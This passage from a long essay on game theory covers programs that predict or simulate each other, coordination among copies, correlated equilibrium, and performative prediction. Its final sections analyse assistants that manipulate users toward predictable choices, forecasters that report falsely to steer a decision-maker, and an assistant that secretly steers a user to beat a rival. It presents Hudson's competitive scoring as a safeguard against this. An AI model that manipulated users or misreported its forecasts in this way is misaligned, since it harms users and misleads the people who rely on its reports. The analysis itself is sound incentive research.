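With ε = 0.1, the matcher plays A about 55 percent of the time, the evader plays it about 50 percent of the time, and each wins about half the rounds. The programs finish, but the simulations gain them practically nothing, because each run uses new random numbers and the simulated action may not be the one the opponent actually plays. Kovařík and colleagues assumed a more powerful simulator that predicts the result of the other player's random choice. Without such a simulator, a program would do about as well by tossing a fair coin instead of simulating.

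### Proofs and shared random numbers

The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* names long running times as a weakness of Oesterheld's method. A program can avoid the long chain by trying to prove what the other program will do. In the coordination game, it could search for a proof that the other program plays A, then play A if it finds one and B if it doesn't. Two programs that do this both play A. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If there were a proof that both programs play A, each program would find it and play A, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, there is such a proof.

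Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the method still works if the programs check only proofs up to some length, provided that the limits are large enough, and the limits can differ. A bigger difficulty is that people can prove very little about what a large neural network will do, whereas they can always run it.

Proofs don't help in matching pennies. Say the matcher plays A if it finds a proof that the evader plays A, and otherwise plays B. The evader plays B if it finds a proof that the matcher plays A, and otherwise plays A. If the matcher found its proof, it would play A, and the evader could prove this by retracing the matcher's search. The evader would then play B, which contradicts the matcher's proof. So the matcher finds no proof and plays B. The evader finds no proof either, because the matcher doesn't play A, so it plays A and wins. It wins only because of the action it happened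 to fall back on. It would have lost if it had looked for a proof that the matcher plays B and fallen back on B.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) treats a chain of simulations as a repeated game in which the innermost simulation is the first round. Oesterheld's programs respond only to the previous round. With three players, their simulations can also multiply without end, because a program that simulates both of the others starts two new simulations with probability 1 − ε. This averages 2 − 2ε new simulations, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2.

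To prevent this, Cooper and colleagues give all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds to simulate. A simulated program receives a shortened copy of the sequence, which puts the program in an earlier round. The simulations must therefore end, and a program can respond to everything that happened in the earlier rounds.

Shared random numbers also help agents that want to match but disagree about which action to match on. In the battle of the sexes, two programs can both play A if a shared coin lands heads and both play B if it lands tails. Each earns 2.5 on average, which they can't both achieve by flipping separate coins. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that simulate each other can't reach every equilibrium that they could reach by comparing source code.

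### Doing the opposite of a forecast

A deterministic predictor uses no private randomness, so an evader that can run it can learn its forecast, do the opposite, and win every round. This is a form of *diagonalization*, named after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every real number. Cantor constructed a number that differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

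Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* uses diagonalization to prove that no program can learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. Given any predictor, another program can generate a sequence by running the predictor on the symbols so far and outputting the opposite of its guess for the next one. The predictor gets every symbol of that sequence wrong.

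For example, a predictor might guess whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It starts by guessing 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. The symbols are now tied again, so the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. This predictor is always wrong, although one that simply alternated its guesses, starting with 1, would predict the whole sequence correctly.

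Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't solve the problem. The program that generates the sequence can simulate the predictor many times, estimate which symbol it is less likely to guess, and choose that one. The predictor will then do hardly any better than chance. Ray Solomonoff's prediction method can learn every sequence that a program can generate, but no program can carry it out.

Legg also shows that powerful predictors must be complex, where the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n must have a complexity of roughly n or more. Such predictors exist, but once n is large enough, a given formal system can't prove that any particular program is one of them. Legg puts this threshold at around 1,000 for a reasonable choice of formal system.

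The sequences that are hard to predict take an extremely long time to generate. If generating the first n symbols of a sequence takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps, a simple predictor can learn the sequence by running every short program and keeping those that match the symbols so far. Learning the sequence this way takes vastly more computation than generating it.

### A contest of computing power

Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both output 0 or 1, having seen the other's earlier outputs. The predictor wins if the outputs match, so the game is repeated matching pennies with the predictor as matcher. A predictor *learns to predict* an evader if it is right in every round from some point on, and an evader *learns to evade* a predictor if the predictor is wrong in every round from some point on.

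Hibbard proves that for any computable limit on running time, one predictor can learn to predict every evader that stays within the limit. After n rounds, this predictor does the following:

1. It runs every evader program of length up to n, within the time limit, and feeds it the predictions made so far.
2. It discards the programs whose outputs differ from what its opponent has played.
3. It takes the first remaining program in a fixed order and predicts that program's next output.

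The opponent's own program eventually joins the list. Only finitely many programs come before it, and each drops out if it ever gives a wrong prediction, so the predictor eventually stops making errors. An evader can use the same method and reverse the answer, which lets it evade every predictor that stays within the computing limit. In both cases the winner needs far more computing time than its opponents. With a limit of 2ⁿ steps, the winner would need more steps by about round 400 than the universe has performed in its history, according to an estimate Hibbard cites.

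Hibbard also experimented with programs that could run. Each program stored its opponent's behaviour in a table, which grew when the program won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one side ended up with all the computing resources and kept them. The contest became stable when the programs made random choices more often. The choices have to be truly random, because a player that imitates randomness with a formula will lose to an opponent with enough computing power to work out the formula.

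In the later paper *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard uses the game to measure intelligence. An earlier measure by Legg and Marcus Hutter gave an agent more credit for doing well in simple environments than in complex ones, and gave it no time to learn before scoring began. Hibbard instead groups evaders into numbered classes of increasing difficulty, based on how much computing time they may use. An agent's intelligence is the number of the hardest class in which it learns to predict every evader. For machines with limited memory, he replaces computing time with the number of internal states and also counts how many rounds the agent needs to learn. Any such machine has a finite score, and there is always another machine with a higher one.

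*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates the general idea behind Hibbard's scale from the scale itself. The idea is that an agent is more intelligent if it defeats opponents whose running times grow faster. Hibbard's scale uses one of many ways to compare growth rates, and the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Hibbard's scale applies to deterministic agents. On the same test, an agent that chose its actions by tossing a fair coin would fail to learn to predict any evader and score zero, although no opponent could beat it on average. The test measures how well an agent can model an opponent and gives no credit for being hard to model.

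### Whether the matcher or the evader has the advantage

Hibbard's proof treats the predictor and the evader alike, since reversing a predictor's outputs makes it an evader. Brand and Dowe (2016) find in *The IMP game* that this symmetry depends on whether the programs always finish.

In one version of repeated matching pennies, each player chooses a program, possibly at random, and receives its long-run share of wins as its payoff. If every program has to finish its calculation in every round, the game has no equilibrium. A matcher that knows the probabilities with which the evader chooses its program can list enough programs to cover 99 percent of the probability, play what the first one would play, and move on to the next after each loss. If the evader's program is on the list, the matcher loses only a limited number of rounds and wins all the rest. The evader can use the same method against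 the matcher, so whatever the two choose, at least one of them could do better by switching.

Suppose programs are allowed to run forever, and a program plays 1 if it halts and accepts, and 0 if it rejects or never finishes. The matcher then has a winning strategy, which is to run the other program and accept when it accepts. An evader would have to accept exactly when the other program doesn't, but in general no program can detect that another will never finish.

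According to Brand and Dowe, Scriven introduced an informal version of this game to argue that humans are inherently unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson later used it to refute him. Their proof implicitly relies on the *halting problem*, the fact that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish.

### A limited supply of random bits

Tossing a fair coin in every round protects a player from any predictor, but this requires a new random bit each time. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) study the case where a player has fewer random bits than rounds.

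Suppose the evader has 80 random bits for 100 rounds, and the matcher knows the evader's program but not the bits. The matcher can list all 2⁸⁰ possible bit strings and what the evader would play with each one. In each round, it plays the action that the evader would take with the majority of the remaining strings, then removes the strings that predicted a different action from the one the evader took.

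If the cases are evenly split, the matcher wins nothing on average but learns one random bit. It wins 1 and learns nothing if they all agree. If they are split three to one, it wins 0.5 on average and learns about 0.81 bits. The expected winnings and the bits learned in a round always add up to at least 1, so over 100 rounds they add up to at least 100. Since the matcher can learn at most 80 bits, it must win at least 20 on average. This minimum holds whether the evader uses all its random bits at the start or spreads them out.

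In a γ-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than γ per round by switching strategies. Budinich and Fortnow show that n-round matching pennies has a γ-equilibrium if and only if both players have (1 − γ)n random bits. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček and Naor study how much randomness equilibria require in a large class of games that includes every two-player zero-sum game.

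No real matcher could check 2⁸⁰ cases in each round. If both players' running time can grow only as a fixed power of the number of rounds, they may need far fewer random bits, because a program can stretch a short random string into a long one that looks random to any opponent with the same limit. Budinich and Fortnow prove that approximate equilibria with so few bits exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography also assumes that such functions exist. A player that can compute for longer than its opponent can use even fewer bits, on the order of the logarithm of n.

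Random play fails to exploit a predictable opponent. *Testing randomness by Matching Pennies* (2015) points out that it is easy not to lose this game but harder not to miss a chance to win. A player that always tosses a coin wins no more often against an opponent that always plays heads than against another coin-tosser. To win more, it has to notice the pattern and act on it, which makes its own play less random.

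### Learning that turns chaotic

Players may also adjust to each other without making forecasts. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Each player used an action more often if it was doing better than the player's average, and less often if it was doing worse.

Sato and colleagues varied what a tie was worth, always giving one player what the other lost. When a tie was worth nothing, how often the players chose each action changed in regular patterns. When it was worth 0.25 to one player, three of the five starting points they list led to chaos, where tiny differences grow exponentially until long-range forecasts become useless. At 0.5, four of the five did. The players never settled on the equilibrium of playing each action a third of the time. On average they earned the same as in equilibrium,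 but their payoffs varied more from moment to moment.

Chaos of this kind needs at least four changing quantities. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly four, because two of each player's three move frequencies can vary independently. Matching pennies has only two, so the same learning rule produces regular cycles. An opponent that can extrapolate a regular cycle can exploit it. Sato and colleagues therefore conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic, since in both cases neither player can forecast the other well enough to gain.

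Chaotic play protects a player less reliably than flipping a coin does, though, because a chaotic learner usually favours some action at any given moment. An opponent that knew how often the learner currently plays each action could exploit this in the next round. *Coupled Replicator Equations* extends the model to players that gradually forget old results, and finds both chaos and repeating cycles.

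### When it pays to be easy or hard to model

An agent in a coordination game benefits from being easy to model. A program that always plays A is about as simple as possible, and a partner can match it after simulating it once. Agents that want to differ also benefit from being easy to model, but at least one of them has to respond to the other, or they may choose the same action every time.

In matching pennies, both agents benefit from being hard to model. Even the matcher does, because an evader that can predict the matcher's action will choose the other one. habryka notes that erratic behaviour forces an opponent to sample its model of an agent more often, so prediction takes more computation. In a coordination game, the same behaviour would force a partner to do this extra sampling.

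In the battle of the sexes, an agent benefits from being easy to model but can do worse by modelling the other agent. Suppose both programs use Oesterheld's method, and each plays its own favourite action when it doesn't simulate. Either one could do better by always playing its favourite without simulating, because the other would then usually follow it. If both do this, both do worse, as when both designers remove their agents' matching preferences.

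Some agents have partners and opponents at the same time, like the pairs in the keep-away task that hold a goal against two adversaries. Such an agent should be easy for its partner to model but hard for its opponents to model. Two partners can achieve both by choosing their actions with a shared secret string of random bits. Each then knows exactly what the other will do, while an opponent without the string can only guess.

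## When the other agent is a copy

An exact copy is the easiest agent to predict. Two copies that run the same deterministic program on the same input take the same action, so an agent that has decided to play A knows that its copy will play A too. Copies that want to match therefore always succeed. If they want to differ, predicting correctly doesn't help, because if one switches to B in response, the other does too.

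In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes two friends with almost identical taste in music, choosing between two concerts on the same evening. One prefers the first concert but would love to hear about the second from his friend Jane, who hears music just as he does. Jane goes to the first concert for the same reason he does. The more alike their tastes are, the more useful her report on the second concert would be to him, but the less likely she is to attend it.

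The value of prediction was calculated for another agent whose action stays fixed while the first agent makes up its mind. A copy's action doesn't stay fixed in this sense. Like a perfect predictor that always matches, a copy takes the same action as the agent whatever that is. The stake m therefore drops out again, and the agent does better with A if

d + w(A) − w(B) > 0.

In *Chicken*, d is −4 for going straight, and w is 6 lower when the other driver goes straight, so two copies both swerve and get 0. Two separate drivers average −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. A separate driver could gain 1 by going straight while the other swerves, but a copy can't because both copies always act the same way.

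Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Hofstadter defends it for agents he calls *superrational*, who are rational, know that the others are too, know that the others know it, and so on. He compares them to two schoolchildren in different places who both divide 507 by 13 and get 39, although neither influences the other. But people who face the same problem don't always reason alike. When Hofstadter gave twenty friends a prisoner's dilemma, fourteen defected and six cooperated.

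Software makes real copies of an agent common. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions self-driving cars that run the same program. It also finds no sharp difference between several copies of an agent and one agent that faces the same decision repeatedly but can't remember having done so.

### Why the names of the actions matter

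The online post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares two games between copies. In the first, each copy names heads or tails, and both earn 1 if they name the same side. They can always win if both choose heads because it comes first in the alphabet. In the second game, they earn 1 only if they name different sides. Copies that don't randomise always lose. If each tosses its own coin, with probability p of heads, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. If their random number generators are also copies and give the same results, they always lose.

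Yet renaming one player's actions turns the first game into the second. According to the post, the reasoning in both games is correct, so we should not expect rational agents to do equally well whatever their actions are called. One reply is that the games are not equivalent for copies. Copies that don't randomise can reach only two of the four outcomes, and both of these pay 1 in the first game and 0 in the second. This seems to explain the puzzle, since the renaming argument requires all four outcomes to be possible.

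Copies also share the names of their actions. Suppose two cars with the same program meet on an east-west road. If the program chooses between its own left and its own right, both cars can keep left and pass safely. If it chooses between the north side and the south side regardless of the car's direction, both cars take the same side and crash. A programmer who describes the actions relative to the car turns a differing problem into a matching problem without changing the road or the cars.

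Copies lose their advantage at matching when they can't use the actions' names to choose between them. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) calls a strategy *action-symmetric* if swapping the names of the two actions leaves it unchanged. In a single round without communication, the only such strategy is to play each action with probability one half. Two copies limited to this strategy, each randomizing independently, would win half the time whether the goal is to match or to differ.

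Tewolde and colleagues give an example with four colours. Two players earn 12 each if they both choose yellow, both choose blue or both choose green, 10 each if they both choose red, and nothing if their choices differ. Players who can't tell the three better colours apart would average 4 each by picking among them at random, so they should choose red. Copies that can use the colours' names could both choose blue, because it comes first alphabetically, and earn 12 each.

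Some authors use an imagined copy to decide what separate players should do. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) proposes that a player should, if possible, avoid any choice that would fail if she played every role herself. Suppose two players win if one chooses A and the other chooses B, or if both choose C. A player who chose A in both roles would lose, as would one who chose B in both, so the principle recommends C. In the plain differing game, it gives no advice because both actions fail the test.

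### How copies with a favourite action should randomise

Copies that toss separate coins still share the probabilities with which they act, and this can change which probabilities are best. Suppose each copy wants to differ, with a stake of size k, and prefers A by d. Their average payoff is highest when both play A with probability

p = 1/2 + d/(4k),

while in the mixed equilibrium between separate agents p is 1/2 + d/(2k). In the game with one comfortable seat, k is 2 and d is 1. The copies should play A with probability 5/8 instead of 3/4, which raises their average payoff from 1.5 to about 1.56.

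Two separate agents could not keep to this agreement, because when one plays A with probability 5/8, the other earns 0.5 more from A than from B. If d is 0, both formulas give 1/2 and the conflict disappears, because the two agents always receive the same payoff. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that in symmetric games with this property, a strategy used by all the agents is a Nash equilibrium if no small change to the shared strategy would improve their payoff.

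### Breaking the symmetry with random bits

A commenter on the post about copies recognised its two games as standard problems in distributed computing, which studies how several processors work together. Matching is an *agreement* problem and differing is a *symmetry-breaking* problem, and researchers in that field don't expect a solution to one to solve the other. Two copies could differ by choosing a leader, for example, who plays A while the other plays B. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that identical deterministic processors can't choose one, because as soon as one declares itself the leader, so do all the others in the same position.

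The post's defence is that communication is no use to exact copies, because each could work out what it would send and would then know what it was about to receive. That is true if the copies are deterministic or share their random numbers. If each has its own random source, they can use the following method:

1. Each copy tosses a coin n times to produce an n-bit number.
2. The copies exchange their numbers.
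3. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller one plays A and the other plays B.
4. If the numbers are equal, each copy tosses another coin to choose its action.

The numbers are equal with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the copies then fail half the time. They therefore succeed with probability

1 − 2⁻ⁿ × 1/2 = 1 − 2^−(n+1).

Without any exchange, the copies succeed half the time. Exchanging one bit each raises this to 75 percent, and ten bits each raises it to about 99.95 percent. They could also keep drawing new numbers until the numbers differ, which is certain to work eventually but has no fixed time limit.

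The copies have to be able to read each other's messages. *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (2025) considers networks in which a processor can detect that a message has arrived but can't use its content. If two identical processors are connected by a single such link, no method that is sure to finish can elect a leader with a probability above 1/2, even if both processors toss coins. That is no better than copies can do in the differing game without communicating.

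Seemingly separate random sources may also be correlated. Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, mention more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices that had generated the same random security keys. They study groups in which some processors share a random source. If all the processors post unsigned messages on a common board, they can elect a leader only if at least one of them has a source that no other processor uses, because processors with the same source always post the same messages.

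Private channels make it easier to choose a leader. Suppose two processors share one source of randomness and three share another. Each of the first two can pair off with one of the three, which leaves one processor to be the leader. With groups of two and four this can fail, because pairing off always leaves an even number. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that the processors are guaranteed to choose a leader eventually, however the channels are arranged, if and only if the group sizes have no common divisor greater than 1.

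Copies that play repeatedly can use their earlier actions instead of messages. The rule from dispersion games also works for them in the differing game, where they lose one round on average before their actions differ. Tewolde and colleagues describe a similar method for matching in the game with four colours. The players first choose at random among the three better colours. After a mismatch, each keeps its own colour or takes the other's with equal probability, and after a match, both keep that colour. They mismatch in 4/3 rounds on average, then earn 12 in every later round.

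### Copies with different numbers

Copies don't need random numbers if they already have different inputs. Another reply to the post was that if the players can see which of them is player 1, that player can take the first option and player 2 the second. The post's defence is that this gives up the guarantee that copies act alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, one of two copies with different player numbers might defect while the other cooperates.

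Wei Dai found that even when copies have numbers, how they use those numbers matters. Suppose a being called Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Dai had proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an overview, the first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, can fail to coordinate with itself. It chooses an action for the input it has received, taking into account what that choice implies about other copies of the program. In Dai's problem, copy 1 might reason as follows:

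1. Suppose that playing A on input 1 implies that the program plays A on input 2. By symmetry, playing B would imply B. Both actions then earn nothing, although the copies could have earned $10 each.
2. Suppose instead that playing A on input 1 implies B on input 2, and that playing B implies A. Both actions then seem to earn $10, so copy 1 might as well play A.
3. Copy 2 reasons in the same way on input 2, and it also plays A. The copies get nothing, and the assumption in step 2 was false.

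Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, is to choose a whole rule that gives an action for each possible input. There are four such rules.

| Rule | Copy 1 plays | Copy 2 plays | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A on input 1, B on input 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on input 1, A on input 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two rules tie for the best result, so the program picks whichever comes first in some fixed order, such as the third rule in the table. Both copies make this calculation without using their own numbers, so they pick the same rule. Each then applies the rule to its own number, and they play different actions. The copies can therefore get the different actions they need by choosing the same rule, which copies always do.

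The words "by symmetry" are open to objection, since 1 and 2 are different inputs and people naturally associate 1 with A. An agent that relied on this association would win, but it would in effect already have a rule for both inputs. Dai wanted to know whether an agent could find the right action just by considering how its copies' choices are related.

Choosing one action at a time can also lead an agent to match on the worse option when the inputs differ. In another example from the overview, someone tosses a coin, shows the result to an agent and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that expects it would have chosen $10 after the other result will choose $10 too. Under UDT 1.1, the agent compares rules that assign a choice to each result, so it always takes the $20.

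### Agents that are similar but not identical

Two agents that run different programs may not choose the same rule. Suppose Omega labels the agents with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2. Copies will put the two symbols in the same order. But if the programs differ, one might put clubs first because it sorts alphabetically, while the other puts spades first because spades rank highest in bridge. The agents would then both play A or both play B.

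This may still be better than tossing coins. If the agents use the same order with probability r, their actions differ with probability r, so an obvious order helps if r is above 1/2. Reading each other's source code would remove the doubt. If they can't do that, one suggestion is for each agent to make itself easy to model and also try to model the other. These aims conflict somewhat, because agents that only respond to each other can end up in the endless simulations described in the previous section.

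### Correlated equilibrium and the traffic light

An outside signal can give the agents different inputs. Robert Aumann introduced the corresponding idea in game theory, *correlated equilibrium*, in 1974. A device picks an outcome at random, with probabilities the agents know, and sends each agent only its own part of that outcome, the action it should take. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

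In *Chicken*, a traffic light can show green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances. The driver with the green light gets 1 by going straight and would get 0 by swerving. The driver with the red light gets −1 by swerving and would get −10 by going straight. Neither wants to disobey, and each averages 0. No signal could give both drivers a higher average, because their payoffs add up to zero whenever they don't crash.

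Two copies get the same average payoff by both swerving as by following the light. But the light also works for separate drivers, who would each be tempted to go straight if they knew the other would swerve. Tewolde and colleagues warn that without a signal, each driver might aim for its preferred equilibrium, and the two would then crash.

In the plain differing game, a light of this kind raises the copies' success rate from 1/2 to 1, provided it shows them different colours. A signal that looks the same to both would help two agents who aren't copies to match, but it wouldn't help copies differ, because they would respond to it identically.

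One commenter on the post about copies prefers correlated equilibrium to Nash equilibrium for describing most real situations, because the surroundings usually offer some signal. The commenter speculates that people may once have used divination, such as reading entrails, to provide one. The post's defence is that correlated equilibrium assumes the signal already has a meaning, such as red for stop. This is a problem for strangers, but copies that receive different signals will at least interpret them by the same rule. Agents that learn over many rounds can also use the history of play as their signal.

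### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter's *Platonia dilemma* extends the problem to twenty players. A trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever telegrams their name, but nobody gets anything if two or more reply. The offer lapses if anyone tries to contact or identify another participant, and the winner may not share the prize.

If all twenty reason alike and don't randomise, either everyone replies or nobody does, and nobody wins. Hofstadter suggests that each should roll a die and reply with probability p. With N players, the chance that exactly one replies is

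Np(1 − p)^(N−1).

Raising p increases this chance until p reaches 1/N and reduces it after that, so the best choice is p = 1/N. With two players, someone wins half the time, as in the differing game. With twenty, someone wins about 37.7 percent of the time, which gives each player a chance of just under 1.9 percent. As N grows, the chance that someone wins falls towards 1/e, or about 36.8 percent.

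A player whose roll means she shouldn't reply might wonder why she shouldn't reply anyway, since she can't win otherwise. If the other nineteen followed their dice, replying would give her a 37.7 percent chance of winning. Hofstadter answers that someone who would ignore an unfavourable roll never really decided to follow the die. If the players reason alike, they will all ignore their unfavourable rolls, and twenty telegrams will arrive. For anyone who doubts her willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result. If the players had numbers from 1 to 20, they wouldn't need dice, because they could all follow the rule that only number 1 replies.

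### Newcomb's problem and one's own simulation

In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent would like the simulation to take one box while the agent itself takes both. Some people therefore regard the problem as an anti-coordination game between an agent and its simulation. Others object that this makes sense only if the predictor really runs a copy, because otherwise there is no second agent.

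The payoff formula gives a different reason to reject the label. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the predictor expected, so d is $1,000 and the matching stake is zero. The agent doesn't want to differ for its own sake, since its worst outcome is to take one box after the predictor expected it to take both. It cares about the prediction, which is worth $1,000,000 and belongs in w. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Lewis argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that it consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

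## Influencing what the other agent does or believes

An agent that dislikes what another agent is likely to do can try to change it. It can influence that choice directly, for example by making one option easier to take. It can also change what the other agent expects it to do, usually by talking. If the two meet repeatedly, it can also act in ways that change what the other learns.

Influence can be valuable even to an agent that has no use for a prediction. The earlier agent with m = 3 and d = 4 always plays A, but it earns 7 when the other agent also plays A and 4 otherwise. If it can raise the probability that the other agent plays A from one half to 1, its average payoff rises from 5.5 to 7.

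### Making the other agent easier to match

Suppose an assistant program earns 1 for correctly naming which of three films a user will watch tonight. The user picks the films with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, so the assistant names the first film and earns 0.4 on average. If it can get the user to pick the first film 70 percent of the time, perhaps by always listing it at the top, it earns an average of 0.7.

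The assistant gets this extra 0.3 whether or not the user is better off. Suppose the user gets 10 from the film that suits his mood and 6 from either of the others. Without the assistant's influence, he always picks the one that suits him. Once the assistant steers him, on 30 percent of all evenings he watches the first film when another would have suited him better, and his average falls from 10 to 8.8. If the assistant had instead shown him that he would enjoy the first film more often than he thought, its reward could have risen by as much.

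With complete control over the user, the assistant would earn 1, the same as with perfect predictions. Control and prediction each make the other less valuable. Once the user picks the first film 70 percent of the time, a perfect prediction adds only 0.3. An assistant that already predicts the user perfectly gains nothing by steering him, unless it also prefers one of the films, for example because it earns a commission on it.

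An assistant that earns 1 for naming a film the user will *not* watch has much less reason to interfere. It can name the third film and earn 0.75 without interfering. It can gain at most another 0.25, by getting him to stop watching that film altogether, and how he chooses between the other two doesn't affect its reward. With only two films, this difference disappears. If the user picks one of them 60 percent of the time, either assistant earns 0.6, and both earn more if his choices become more regular.

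A partner in a coordination game has no reason to resist this kind of steering, whereas an opponent in matching pennies does.

### A forecaster that steers the decision

Forecasters want their forecasts to match the outcome, but a forecast can change the outcome, which researchers call *performative prediction*. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. Patients of a certain type die 90 percent of the time without extra care and 20 percent with it.

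Suppose the hospital rates its forecaster by the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Log scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. If the forecast can't affect the outcome, an honest forecast has the best average score.

Here, though, a forecast above 70 percent leads to extra care, which saves most of the patients, so the forecast turns out to be much too high. A forecast of 70 percent or less leads to no extra care, and 90 percent of the patients die. The forecast with the best average score is exactly 70 percent, the closest the forecaster can get to 90 percent without triggering the extra care.

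The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Neither forecast can then change the chances it describes, but the forecaster can still influence which treatment the hospital chooses. If it honestly reports a 20 percent chance of death with extra care and a 90 percent chance without, the hospital provides the care and the forecaster scores −0.50 on average. If it falsely reports a 95 percent chance with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the forecaster scores −0.33 on average, because the hospital tests only its honest forecast of 90 percent. The forecaster gains by lying because a 90 percent chance is easier to forecast than a 20 percent chance, not because it prefers deaths.

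Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no complete solution with one forecaster if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A designer could reward the forecaster more for good outcomes, but would then have to specify how good each outcome is. The decision maker could also choose at random among all the actions, so that any forecast might be tested, but she would occasionally have to take an action she expected to be terrible.

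### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other forecasters j.

Here, s is an ordinary score such as the log score, pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for the action taken, and q is the true set of probabilities. With two forecasters, one forecaster's gain is the other's loss. If they forecast equally well, both get zero whichever action the decision maker takes, so neither gains by steering her towards an outcome that is easy to forecast.

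The decision maker also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker believes whichever forecast makes an action look better, which an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024), calls the *optimistic* rule. Suppose both of the hospital's forecasters claim that 95 percent of patients would die with extra care. The hospital withholds the care and both forecasters get zero. But if one of them switches to the true figure of 20 percent, the hospital believes that forecast and provides the care. The honest forecaster's log score then averages −0.50 and the other's −2.41, so the honest one gains about 1.9 and the other loses the same amount.

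Making a bad action look good doesn't work either. The decision maker takes the action, and a rival that forecast its result honestly scores better. Assuming every forecaster knows the true probabilities, Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she would have chosen if she had known them too, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, and concludes that honesty is unlikely to arise by default.

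Forecasts for the actions not taken can still be inaccurate, but if the forecast for one of them is wrong enough, a rival can profit by persuading the decision maker to take that action. If she is willing to choose at random among several good actions, she can get honest forecasts for all of them without risking the terrible ones.

She could also base her decision on the average forecast. With two forecasters, this works for most ordinary preferences, but with three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average enough to change her decision. The 2024 version shows that averaging works again if forecasters can form groups, because the others can then act together against a forecaster that lies.

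Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and the simulated decision maker was more likely to take actions whose forecasts looked better to her. The forecasting models' training took account of how their forecasts affected the decision maker's choice, which directly encouraged the models to steer her.

Models trained only on their own score were the most accurate about the action the decision maker took, because they steered her towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her payoff stopped improving early. When Hudson scored the models against a competing forecast, their accuracy and her payoff both kept rising. The competing forecast came from either an identical copy of the model or the same model with some of its units randomly switched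 off.

In a second test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that simply stopped rewarding it. The results are encouraging, but they come from a very small artificial problem.

### What the competition leaves unsolved

The method is less secure when the forecasters know different things. Suppose two programs predict how much a user will enjoy films, and one wrongly predicts that he will hate a particular film. The other gains whenever he watches that film, so it has a reason to steer him towards it. Training the programs together may keep such differences small, but it isn't clear how small they need to be.

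An assistant that secretly steers the user creates a gap between its own success rate and its rival's. In the example with three films, suppose the assistant's reward is its success rate minus the rival's. If both know that the user picks the first film 40 percent of the time, both name it and get zero. If the assistant openly steers him to pick it 70 percent of the time, both still get zero. But if it secretly gets him to pick the third film 70 percent of the time and the first only 15 percent, it names the third film while its rival still names the first, and its reward is 0.55. The competition therefore removes the incentive to steer only when the rival also knows about the steering.

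Two forecasters could also cooperate if training gave them goals other than their scores. Even when the method works as intended, it only removes one reason to steer the decision. A forecaster with another reason to steer it loses nothing by doing so if its forecasts stay as good as its rival's.

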